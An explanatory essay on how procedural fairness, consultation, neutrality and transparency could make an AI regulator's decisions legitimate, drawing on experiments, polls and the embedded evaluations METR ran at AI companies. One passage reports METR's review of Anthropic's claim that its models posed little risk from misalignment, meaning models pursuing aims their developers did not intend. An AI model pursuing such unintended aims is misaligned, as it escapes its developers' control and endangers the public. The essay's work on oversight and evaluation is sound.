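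People may have preferred the stakeholders to the mini-public because the stakeholders had more power. In the version without a comment period, the FAA adopted whatever the stakeholders agreed on, but it only considered the mini-public's views. However, a second experiment gave the two groups similar power over the first draft, and people still preferred the stakeholders by a wide margin. They may have thought that pilots and safety advocates knew more about flying than a random group. They might not feel the same about a panel of AI executives, since groups like those behind the ARI letter object to companies setting the standards at all.

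The participants also came from an online panel that paid them $1 each, and about two-thirds had a college degree, a much higher share than in the US population. Few of them probably cared much about when pilots retire, and the question doesn't divide Republicans from Democrats the way a decision about AI might.

More importantly, nobody learned what the FAA decided. People therefore rated the process without knowing whether they had won or lost, whereas the software owner already knows he has lost. Feinstein and Walters cite a Belgian experiment by Jan Beyers and Sarah Arras that is relevant to his case. It found that consulting people about environmental regulations made others more willing to accept the decisions as well as the process.

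In real life, most people don't know how an agency reached its decision. Feinstein and Walters answer that people find out when a decision affects them, and that they then care more about having a say than survey respondents do. This is plausible for the software owner, who has good reason to look into how the agency treated firms like his, but less so for the teacher, who will learn about the consultation only if a journalist reports it.

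Companies do comment on rules themselves, and there is some evidence that this affects their conduct. In a field experiment in Vietnam, published in 2019, Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig gave randomly chosen firms the chance to comment on a draft regulation. These firms came to think better of the government's authority to regulate and were more willing to let auditors into their factories. This is encouraging for an AI agency, which would also depend on access to companies. But the Vietnamese firms were not used to having a say. The largest AI developers already have lobbyists and publish their own draft laws, so one more chance to comment might mean little to them.

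### How long people will wait

Consultation takes time, and critics such as Bagley think agencies already spend too long on it. Feinstein and Walters made people weigh participation against delay in their second study, a conjoint experiment. It measured support rather than acceptance. They showed 1,800 people six pairs of processes for deciding the pilots' retirement age and asked which process in each pair they preferred. The processes varied in who wrote the first draft, how the FAA took comments, whether it had a public advocate and how much time these steps added. The added time ranged from four months to eight and a half years, based on how long real FAA rules have taken.

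People didn't much mind the shorter delays. They chose 56.8 per cent of the processes that added 4 months and 55 per cent of those that added 18 months. The first delay that clearly put people off was 25 months, about how long a typical FAA rule takes, when the figure fell to 49.6 per cent. The figure was 40.7 per cent at 51 months and 35.3 per cent at 102.

People would wait longer for some features than for others. The last column of this table compares a slow process that included a given feature with a faster one that left it out and added only four months.

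| Feature | Chosen with it | Chosen without it | When people stopped preferring the slower process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder deliberation | 61.5% | 40.3% | Between 51 and 102 months |
| Balanced outreach | 59.9% | 38.6% | Still preferred it at 102 months |
| Public advocate | 53.1% | 46.9% | About 25 months |
| Open invitation | 51.5% | 38.6% | After about 51 months |
| Mini-public | 48.0% | 40.3% | About 25 months |

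The open invitation did much better here than in the first experiment, probably because Feinstein and Walters compared it with something different. In the first experiment, people who read the barest account read nothing about comments. In the second, they read that the FAA did not accept comments from outsiders. An earlier study of food and drug rules by Alexander Ruder and Neal Woods fits this explanation. It found that fair procedures did little to make people think a rule was legitimate, but that openly going without them could do harm. People seem to mind an agency refusing comments more than they value it inviting them.

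An AI agency that dropped the comment period to save time would therefore be taking a risk, but these results may overstate how long people would wait for an AI rule. The existing retirement age stayed in force while the FAA deliberated, and nobody suggested that waiting was dangerous. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a testing standard that took an extra two years might arrive after the models it was written for. People who fear those models might be much less patient, while a developer who opposes the standard would welcome the delay. An agency could issue a temporary standard and consult on the permanent one, but the experiment didn't include that option.

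### Ordinary people chosen by lot

A *mini-public* is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and give recommendations. It is meant to solve the teacher's problem, since people like her take part even if she doesn't. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien write in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders give more support to both the group and its conclusions when they see the members as "people like them".

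So it matters who the members are. In an experiment that Feinstein and Walters describe, Micha Germann asked 1,308 people in Ireland whether the country should introduce a universal basic income, then told each person that parliament had decided the opposite of what they wanted. Some also read that a mini-public had considered the question first and reached the same conclusion as parliament. Everyone in this experiment was therefore in the software owner's position.

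When the mini-public closely matched the Irish population, people thought the decision was fairer and were more willing to accept it. Both ratings were about 0.6 standard deviations higher than when parliament had decided alone, a large effect for a single piece of information. The effect shrank by about half or more if university graduates, or people who disagreed with the respondent, were overrepresented by five percentage points. It disappeared if people who disagreed were overrepresented by 20 points.

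The balance of opinion in a real mini-public often differs from the public's by five points or more. If a country is evenly split on whether to pause AI development and organisers draw 50 people at random, one side will exceed its share by more than five points about half the time. Refusals make this worse. When organisers invited people at random to the G1000, a Belgian citizens' summit in 2011, only 3 per cent agreed to come. People who are excited or frightened by AI would probably be more willing than others to give up their weekends to discuss it. Organisers can correct for this by choosing members partly by their opinions, but they can balance only a few characteristics in a group that small.

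Germann told people exactly how far the group differed from the population. Newspapers rarely do this, so small imbalances probably matter less in practice, though on a heated issue the losing side would have good reason to look for them. The benefit may also be smaller outside Ireland. The Irish government has held several well-known citizens' assemblies, and 88 per cent of the participants had heard of the idea. In a study of three US states, Kristinn Mar and John Gastil found that people mostly did not trust mini-publics.

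Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports conjoint experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. People in all three countries found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to let them make decisions. Most wanted them to supplement existing institutions. A mini-public on AI would therefore probably be advisory, so the government could reject its recommendations.

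### When officials ignore the advice

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a money game that John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse used to study people whose views are ignored. One player divided $20 with another and always kept $17. Some of the players receiving the money had a chance to speak first. They thought the decision-maker was less fair, and were less satisfied with the result, than players who had said nothing.

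The opposite happened to the students who spoke too late. They couldn't influence the decision either, but they knew that before they spoke, and the experimenter gained nothing by ignoring them. In the money game, the decision-maker appeared to listen and then kept most of the money for himself. The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues had described this kind of reaction in the 1970s, and psychologists call it the *frustration effect*. A chance to speak raises people's hopes, and they can end up angrier than if nobody had asked them.

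An AI agency can reduce the risk by saying at the start what a consultation can change. If Congress has already fixed the size of model that needs a licence, for example, officials would be unwise to ask the public where the threshold should be.

Van Dijk and Lefevere tested whether people get annoyed on other people's behalf in a 2020 experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Some read mock newspaper articles about a mini-public, a group of 50 randomly chosen citizens who had advised the Flemish government on how to spend €10 million on transport. The group recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither, depending on the article. Others read that the government had made the decision without a mini-public.

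When the government adopted both measures, people rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when there was no mini-public, and they were 0.45 points more willing to accept the decision. When it adopted neither, both ratings were lower than with no mini-public, by 0.64 points for fairness and 0.53 for acceptance. Trust in the Flemish government also fell slightly, by about a quarter of a point.

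Adopting only one of the two measures also seemed to lower ratings, by 0.15 to 0.32 points compared with having no mini-public. This result is tentative because Van Dijk and Lefevere made no prediction about this case, but partial adoption is the most common outcome in practice. In an OECD count of 55 mini-publics that they cite, governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50%, and none in 10%. A government that accepts 15 of 20 recommendations may get a better reception than one that accepts one of two, but the experiment could not test this.

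The participants were older, better educated and more interested in politics than the average Fleming, and they were more often men. That may have made them quicker to notice a snub. Adopting the advice made people think the process was fairer whether or not they liked the chosen measures, but it didn't clearly make those who disliked the measures most more willing to accept them.

*Scaling Up* (Germann, 2022), another experiment, found a milder penalty. The benefits of a mini-public could vanish when the Irish parliament didn't follow its advice, but people were no less satisfied than if there had been no mini-public. In both experiments, ignoring the advice left a government no better off than if it hadn't asked, but the results differ on whether it left the government worse off.

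A government may have good reasons for turning down advice, especially on a technical subject. Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien, in *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*, studied how people react when politicians and mini-publics disagree. According to Feinstein and Walters's summary of the published results, people thought a decision was less legitimate when the government disregarded the mini-public, but the government's explanation partly offset this. This helps explain why people can dislike seeing a mini-public ignored and still not want it to have the final say. They may be content for officials to decide as long as those officials take the advice seriously.

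People may resent an empty consultation, but the legal scholar and psychologist Robert MacCoun worried that they might not. In a 2005 review, he called procedural fairness a double-edged sword because authorities can use people's liking for fair procedures to win them over with few concessions and distract them from unfair results. The students who were pleased to give their opinion on a target that was already final show how this could happen.

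Whether an empty consultation backfires depends partly on whether people find out that it had no influence. The Flemish participants read in the article that the government had rejected both recommendations. An agency that received 20,000 comments on an AI rule and never said what it had done with them might face no backlash, though the people who commented would be more likely to notice. Borońska-Hryniewiecka argues in *Consulting Citizens?* that recommendations from the European Commission's citizens' panels are only loosely connected to the places where politicians actually decide, which feeds the suspicion that the panels exist to justify policies the Commission has already chosen.

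### Public consultations on AI

AI companies have run some of the best-known public consultations on AI, mostly about how a chatbot should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a model. Online, the participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The principles they agreed on overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The participants put more weight than Anthropic had on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

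Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles and found that it showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on the company's own principles. The company did not switch its commercial models to the public version, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. This would count as partial adoption in the Flemish experiment, though only a small part was adopted. But Anthropic had presented the project as research and hadn't promised to follow the results, so participants had less reason to feel let down.

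OpenAI did something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes, put off others and declined the rest. It published the outcome of each proposal, so participants could check what effect their rankings had. Participants had less chance to learn about the subject or debate it with one another than members of a mini-public would.

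Both companies had money at stake when they decided which suggestions to follow. In that respect, they were more like the player who kept $17 than the experimenter who set the students' target. Someone who distrusts AI companies could easily conclude that each followed the suggestions that cost it little. A public agency with no product to sell would have an advantage here, though people might suspect it of other motives.

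Neither company's published results show whether people who took no part thought any better of the rules afterwards. A company or an agency could easily find out by telling a random half of a survey sample about the consultation and its outcome, then asking everyone, including people who opposed a particular rule, whether they accepted it. Until someone does this, the best evidence on how the teacher would react to a consultation on AI comes from experiments about pilots, buses and a basic income.

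## Neutrality and the choice of who decides

An authority can listen to everyone and still favour one side, so people who have had their say may doubt that it was impartial.

*Neutrality* means making decisions consistently and on evidence, without a stake in the result. Leventhal's list of requirements also included a way to correct mistakes, which belongs here because even an unbiased agency will sometimes get a test wrong. In the licence case, each part could fail separately:

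- **Consistency.** The agency refuses the company's model because it can plan an attack on a power grid, then licenses a rival's model that can do the same.
- **Evidence.** The agency refuses the model after an alarming newspaper story, although its own testers found nothing.
- **No stake in the result.** The official who signs the refusal owns shares in the rival.
- **Correction of errors.** The testers ran the wrong version of the model, and the agency has no procedure for a retest.

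An agency can't always satisfy all four at once. If researchers discover that its standard test misses a dangerous ability, following the evidence means giving the next applicant a stricter test than the last one faced. The agency could restore consistency by retesting models already on sale, but their makers would complain that it had changed the rules after the fact.

Outsiders can check some of these things more easily than others. The teacher can't judge a test report, and a new agency has made too few decisions for anyone to see whether it is consistent. But she can learn from the news who appoints the agency's head and who pays its testers. So people will probably judge a young agency's neutrality mainly by who is in charge of it.

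### Officials with and without a political stake

Researchers rarely vary neutrality by itself. In the Queensland trial, for example, police told drivers that the stop was random, but also asked for their views and thanked them. *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (Feinstein, 2025) came closer to isolating one part of neutrality, the absence of a political stake.

Participants read about the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States. It was considering a rule to stop banks from refusing loans to industries they disliked, such as gun manufacturers and oil companies. Some read that political appointees made the agency's policy and that President Biden had picked appointees who shared his views. Others read that civil servants made the policy and that the agency could not consider applicants' politics when hiring.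 Everyone then rated how accountable the agency was "to people like you" on a seven-point scale.

People rated the agency 0.30 points higher when civil servants were in charge. The difference is small and barely statistically significant. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about civil servants would give the higher rating about 54 per cent of the time. Half of the participants had voted for Trump in 2020 and half for Biden, which should largely cancel out their feelings about Biden himself.

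Accountability also differs from neutrality, since someone could think a civil servant is impartial but answers to nobody. A cleaner experiment would describe the same official each time and vary only whether he owned shares in a company the rule affected.

### Experts, the public or the president

American lawyers have argued for decades about what could make an unelected agency legitimate. Some say expertise, and others say public participation. Several Supreme Court justices have favoured a third answer, that an agency's power is legitimate when it comes from a president everyone can vote for. Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, tested all three ideas on 9,078 Americans.

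Each person read about one decision by one agency. Some read that agency experts, hired for their training, had written the policy and that politicians could not fire them for disagreeing. Others read that the agency had invited public comments and answered them in a report. A third group read that the president had called for the policy and could dismiss the agency's head at will, and that the president's aides had approved the final version. For comparison, a fourth group read a passage of similar length about how agencies publish regulations. Everyone rated how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from 1 to 7.

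| Decision | Comparison text | Experts | Public comment | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban most loans with interest above 36% | 5.44 | 5.66 | 5.59 | 5.17 |
| Limit truckers to ten hours' work a day | 5.57 | 5.76 | 5.68 | 5.53 |
| Let power plants emit 10% more pollution | 3.42 | 3.65 | 3.56 | 3.59 |

Expertise raised the ratings of all three decisions by about 0.2 points, and each increase was statistically significant. Public comment raised them by 0.11 to 0.15 points, but none of these increases was clear on its own. The evidence was somewhat stronger when Feinstein combined the results for the three agencies. Presidential control lowered the rating of the loan ban by 0.27 points and had no clear effect on the other two decisions.

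The comparison group took part in 2023 and the others in 2022, so events in between could have affected the results. However, people who read a shorter comparison text in 2022 gave slightly lower ratings than the 2023 comparison group, so comparing against them makes the effect of expertise look larger.

Even so, the effect is modest. There is only a 53 or 54 per cent chance that someone who read about experts would give a higher rating than someone who read the comparison text. The decision itself seems to have mattered far more. People, Trump and Biden voters alike, rated the pollution decision about two points lower than the others whichever text they read. Feinstein suggests that this was because they disliked the policy. He didn't define "legitimate" for participants, so some may have used the word to mean that they agreed with the decision, although he found that people could tell legitimacy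 from support.

We can't tell which part of the expert text raised the ratings, because it mentioned technical training, protection from politicians, and a published report in which the employees explained their reasons. In a separate check, people who read the expert text rated the agency's use of expertise only about 0.3 points higher than other people did, while the text about comments raised ratings of public involvement by more than three points. Perhaps people already assumed that agencies employ experts, and learned from the text that politicians couldn't pressure those experts. That would fit the preference for civil servants at the OCC.

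The results on presidential control depended partly on who was president. Trump voters thought decisions were more legitimate when they read that President Trump had influenced them. Reading about Biden's influence had no clear overall effect on Trump voters, and reading about either president's influence had no clear overall effect on Biden voters. Trust in real agencies also changes with the presidency. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. An AI agency that relied on the president for its legitimacy could lose one party's confidence and gain the other's whenever a president from a different party took office.

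An agency may not benefit from advertising its independence. In another part of the OCC experiments, people who read that the president controlled the agency in several ways rated its accountability at 3.43, and those who read that the law shielded it from him in all of those ways rated it at 3.67. People who instead read about the agency's headquarters and internal divisions rated it at 3.82. Feinstein suggests that thinking about how officials make policy may lead people to notice the drawbacks of whichever arrangement they read about. Presidential control lowered the rating more than independence did, and which president the text named made little difference here.

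Congress may also find it hard to make an AI agency independent. The Supreme Court has struck down several laws that limited the president's power to dismiss agency leaders. Congress could still try to leave model testing to career staff hired for technical skill, but many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for or own shares in the companies that build it. An AI agency may therefore have to choose between officials who know the subject well and officials with no stake in it, a choice that the experiments on loans and truckers didn't offer.

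### Whom people want to govern AI

The broadest experiment on AI itself is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, using a conjoint design in which participants chose between pairs of proposed regulations for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally.

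People favoured safety by 12 percentage points, choosing roughly 56 per cent of the proposals that put safety first and 44 per cent of those that put innovation first. This preference appeared in all seven countries, though in China the difference could have been due to chance. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong and varied by country.

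| Country | Government or companies? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

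Lundgren and Tallberg think people in countries whose governments are less well equipped to regulate complex technology may be more open to letting companies do it. They also note that China and the United States lead in AI, so people there may see less to gain from sharing control. Preferences also varied with how AI was used. People had no clear preference between government and companies for workplace AI, but they wanted government in charge of AI in policing and warfare.

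In the same survey, people who trusted their government were no more likely than people who didn't to say that AI requires regulation, so support for regulation doesn't indicate trust in the regulator.

The experiment varied the rules' aims and the body in charge, but not how that body would reach its decisions. Participants didn't learn whether it would hear objections, follow evidence or allow appeals. Lundgren and Tallberg plausibly argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, but their experiment measured only preferences, not compliance. It can't show whether a neutral procedure would lead someone who puts innovation first, like the software owner, to accept a rule that puts safety first.

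A direct question produces a much wider gap between safety and innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Seventy-six per cent chose safety and 12 per cent chose innovation.

Part of the difference comes from the design of a conjoint experiment. If the researchers chose each feature independently, both proposals had the same aim in about half of the pairs, and the aim could not affect those choices. A 12-point gap would then mean that safety won about 62 per cent of the time when the two aims differed. Participants also had to weigh who would be in charge, whereas poll respondents could choose safety without giving anything up. The 12-point figure is also an average over seven countries, and Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

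### How the options shape the answer

In American polls, most people say they want more regulation of AI. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more and 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more, as did 62 per cent of frequent AI users.

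Even on a simple question about how much to regulate AI, people's answers depend on the wording. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked whether government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-five per cent said too little, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. The question was about the government's record, so some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise an administration they supported. Navigator found a smaller difference between the parties, 74 to 61 per cent, when it asked whether people wanted more regulation.

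People who want rules may also doubt the institutions that would make them. Most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the government to write new AI regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Most also thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

Polls disagree much more about who should regulate. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74 per cent of voters wanted AI regulated by "a bipartisan government agency", according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, and got these answers:

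| Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside the government and AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency focused on AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Support for a government agency was 74 per cent in the Harris poll and 33 per cent in Navigator's, taken within a few weeks of each other. Harris described the agency as "bipartisan", which suggests that neither party would control it. Navigator used no such label and offered independent experts as an alternative. Someone content with either could easily have supported the agency in the Harris poll but chosen the experts in Navigator's.

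The independent experts' lead is also smaller than it looks, because people could choose three options and just over half still left the experts out. The phrase "independent experts" is appealing because it leaves out everything that might cause an argument, such as who would appoint the experts, who would pay them, and whether they could stop a company from releasing a model. To stop a release, they would need legal powers, and many people would then regard them as part of the government.

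The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses the word "independent". In September, 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development". The question usefully includes a trade-off, which many polls leave out. But one person might take "independent" to mean a federal agency and another a group of scientists, and both could answer yes. The same poll found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people may have just meant independent of them.

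Pollsters also decide which questions to ask. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) surveyed politically competitive areas on AI and 13 other topics, and found agreement between the parties on most policies. Its researchers had chosen the questions because earlier surveys had found support for them in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, which probably describes the same research, reports overwhelming support for a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. The support may be real, but a survey with questions chosen this way can't show how much the parties agree about AI policy in general.

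The pollsters didn't ask people to imagine a decision that goes against them. The software owner could tell every pollster that he wants independent experts to regulate AI, then reject the experts' authority when they block the release of the model he needs.

### How independent the evaluators are

Outside experts can test an unreleased model only if somebody lets them in. At present that is mostly the company that made it.

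In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

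OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model has been released.

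One worry is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Both companies chose whom to invite, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR works with both, so a harsh report on one might also make the other more cautious about what it shares.

Money can create a similar problem. METR has said in the past that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. An evaluator can also have ties to a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a rival partly owns one of OpenAI's four assessors. OpenAI could point to the investment if it disliked a finding, and sceptical members of the public might wonder about it too, though it doesn't show that Goodfire's work is biased.

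There is good evidence from pollution auditing that such arrangements can distort results. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment alone.

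METR's record so far is more encouraging. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November it added that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. An evaluator anxious to please would probably not have published either criticism. Still, this is one organisation over a few weeks, and outsiders can't see what any evaluator leaves out.

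Anthropic also used its power to redact when METR published its assessment of that speed-up. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the company being assessed made the decision. Even a short redaction can remove what a reader most needs to check the conclusion.

The companies' defenders can reply that an evaluator with some ties to a company is more useful than an independent one because it has far more access. An evaluator with no ties can test only what the public can use. It can't examine a model before release, see how staff use it internally or check whether the monitoring works. METR, for example, based its estimate of Anthropic's progress on internal data that no outsider could have collected.

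That argument strongly supports giving evaluators access but only weakly supports letting the company control it, as Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners shows. Banks pay the fees that fund the OCC's examiners, but a bank can't choose its examiner, narrow the inspection or end it after a bad report. Congress could give AI evaluators the same protection by requiring companies to admit them, having a public body assign them, and letting a court settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act's plan to license independent verifiers would help exclude incompetent ones, but it would do less for neutrality if developers could still choose their own verifier and replace one whose findings they disliked.

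## Transparency and published reasons

Even an impartial evaluator has to persuade people who will never observe its work. In the licence case, the agency's testers found that the model could plan an attack on a power grid. The best evidence for this finding is the plan itself, which the agency cannot safely publish.

*Transparency* is public access to how an authority reached a decision, including its reasons. The agency could open its *deliberation* by broadcasting the meeting at which officials argue about the refusal. It could open its *evidence* by publishing the test results and the testers' methods. Or it could publish its *reasons* by explaining in a few pages why those results justified a refusal. Institutions often do one of these without the others. A jury hears the evidence in public, but it deliberates in secret and usually doesn't explain its verdict. Appeal judges also confer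 in private, but they publish long explanations.

A software owner who watched an agency's meeting might hear an official raise the objection he would have made. He might also see officials trade favours or admit that they didn't understand the test. Curry (2015) expects this problem in Congress, and argues that the more people know about how it made a law, the less they will like the law. Officials who know they have an audience may also have the real argument in private.

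Few people besides specialists would read the test results, but specialists could tell everyone else whether the results held up. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for this kind of openness. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants those scientists to be able to form their own views on the difficult judgements. They could then also spot an evaluator that had been too lenient with a company. But if the agency's tests were weak, specialists would say so, and they could disagree about even good tests.

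The owner is most likely to read the reasons. He may find in them a purpose he shares, even if he would have weighed the competing concerns differently. However, officials can write a respectable explanation for a decision they made for other reasons, and a reader who suspects this will not be reassured by it.

### When openness helps

In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) ran vignette experiments about representatives making decisions in schools. They compared how willing people were to accept open and closed procedures.

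Openness could raise acceptance, but so could a careful explanation afterwards. In a 2011 version of the study, De Fine Licht and colleagues report that decision-makers who met behind closed doors could raise acceptance significantly just by giving their reasons later. Letting people watch the whole process worked better only when the debate they saw was close to ideal, with respectful and rational argument. The researchers call it naïve to expect a simple link between more openness and more legitimacy.

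Real meetings are rarely ideal debates, so this evidence suggests that explaining a refusal in writing would work as well for an AI agency as broadcasting an ordinary meeting about it. But most people know roughly how schools work, so they can judge a reason for a school decision much more easily than one about power grids. The experiments also measured whether people accepted the procedure, not whether they believed anyone had the right to decide.

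Openness may do less to make decisions seem legitimate when lives are at stake. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) noted studies in which openness had made decisions seem less legitimate, and proposed that the effect depends on the subject of the decision. The experiment, which had more than 1,000 participants according to Business of Government (2014), found openness less effective for decisions that traded off human life or well-being. Psychologists call some choices of this kind taboo trade-offs, because many people find it offensive to weigh a life against money or convenience.

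AI safety rules involve many such choices. To explain the licence refusal frankly, the agency might say that it had weighed a small chance of a deadly blackout against a delay to medical research. A patient waiting for that research might find that explanation harder to accept than a bland statement about public safety, although it gives her more to judge the agency by.

When the European Union negotiated trade agreements with the United States and Canada in the 2010s, critics attacked the talks for taking place behind closed doors. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* used an experiment in a representative German survey to test whether secrecy affects what people think of the resulting policy. A lack of transparency reduced support for the policy, though it may not have reduced acceptance of it.

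In American rulemaking, secrecy may reduce legitimacy more than openness increases it. Ruder and Woods (2020) found this pattern for food and drug rules in *Procedural Fairness and the Legitimacy of Agency Rulemaking*. Making the process more transparent and involving more participants had a clearer effect on how fair people thought it was. As in the police trials, it was easier to get people to see the procedure as fair than to change what they thought of the authority's decisions.

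People's prior assumptions may explain why reasons helped in the school experiments while fair procedures added little here. If Americans assume that a federal agency explains its rules, they learn nothing from hearing that it did, but they would be surprised to hear that it refused. They may expect less of a school. If so, an AI agency can't expect much credit for publishing its reasons, but it would be foolish not to publish them. A good explanation may also limit the damage from an unpopular choice, as it did when governments overruled a mini-public in the experiments by Goovaerts and colleagues.

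### Reasons that a court can check

In *The Reasoning State* (2022), the legal scholar Edward Stiglitz argues that the reasons American agencies give for their rules are more credible because a court may examine them. A legislator can vote for a law as a favour to a donor and claim a nobler purpose, and judges will seldom look into the real motive. An agency has to explain its rule, point to evidence for it and answer serious objections, and someone harmed by the rule can ask a court to check. The court considers the explanation the agency gave at the time, not a better one that its lawyers thought of later, and can set the rule aside if that explanation doesn't hold up. Stiglitz thinks this credibility is an important part of why legislatures hand power to agencies.

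A dispute over the 2020 census shows how the check works. The Commerce Department said it wanted to ask people about citizenship to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. In 2019 the Supreme Court compared this explanation with evidence of how the department had made its decision, concluded that it seemed contrived, and sent the matter back to the department. The government then dropped the question.

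The judges could do this because they had the department's records. A court could check an AI agency's reasons for refusing a licence in the same way, but only if it could see the test results. The results would not have to be public. An AI company that publishes reasons for trusting its own model faces no comparable check unless a law creates one.

The prospect of court review can also reassure only people who know about it. The chief executive's lawyers will know, but the teacher may not. She may not learn much from the published reasons either, because an agency that expects a lawsuit writes for judges and can produce hundreds of pages.

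### What METR could not publish

METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic shows how these problems arise in practice. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could improve faster than anyone can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data.

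METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also published an estimate, based on benchmark scores, that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, and a guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

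The redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This right was broader than the power to make "narrow" redactions that the company described in October, although this investigation had begun two months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

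METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR used this right and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

The missing evidence makes METR's conclusion hard to check. When METR included models from all developers, its benchmark estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Someone who favours 1.4 can't examine the hidden evidence that might change their mind, and has to trust METR's judgement that the true figure is probably nearer 2. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

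Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company withholds some information because malicious people could use it and some because it is commercially sensitive. The redactions in METR's assessment were commercial, meant to keep other developers from speeding up. This could be a safety concern, since faster rivals might leave even less time for testing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more.

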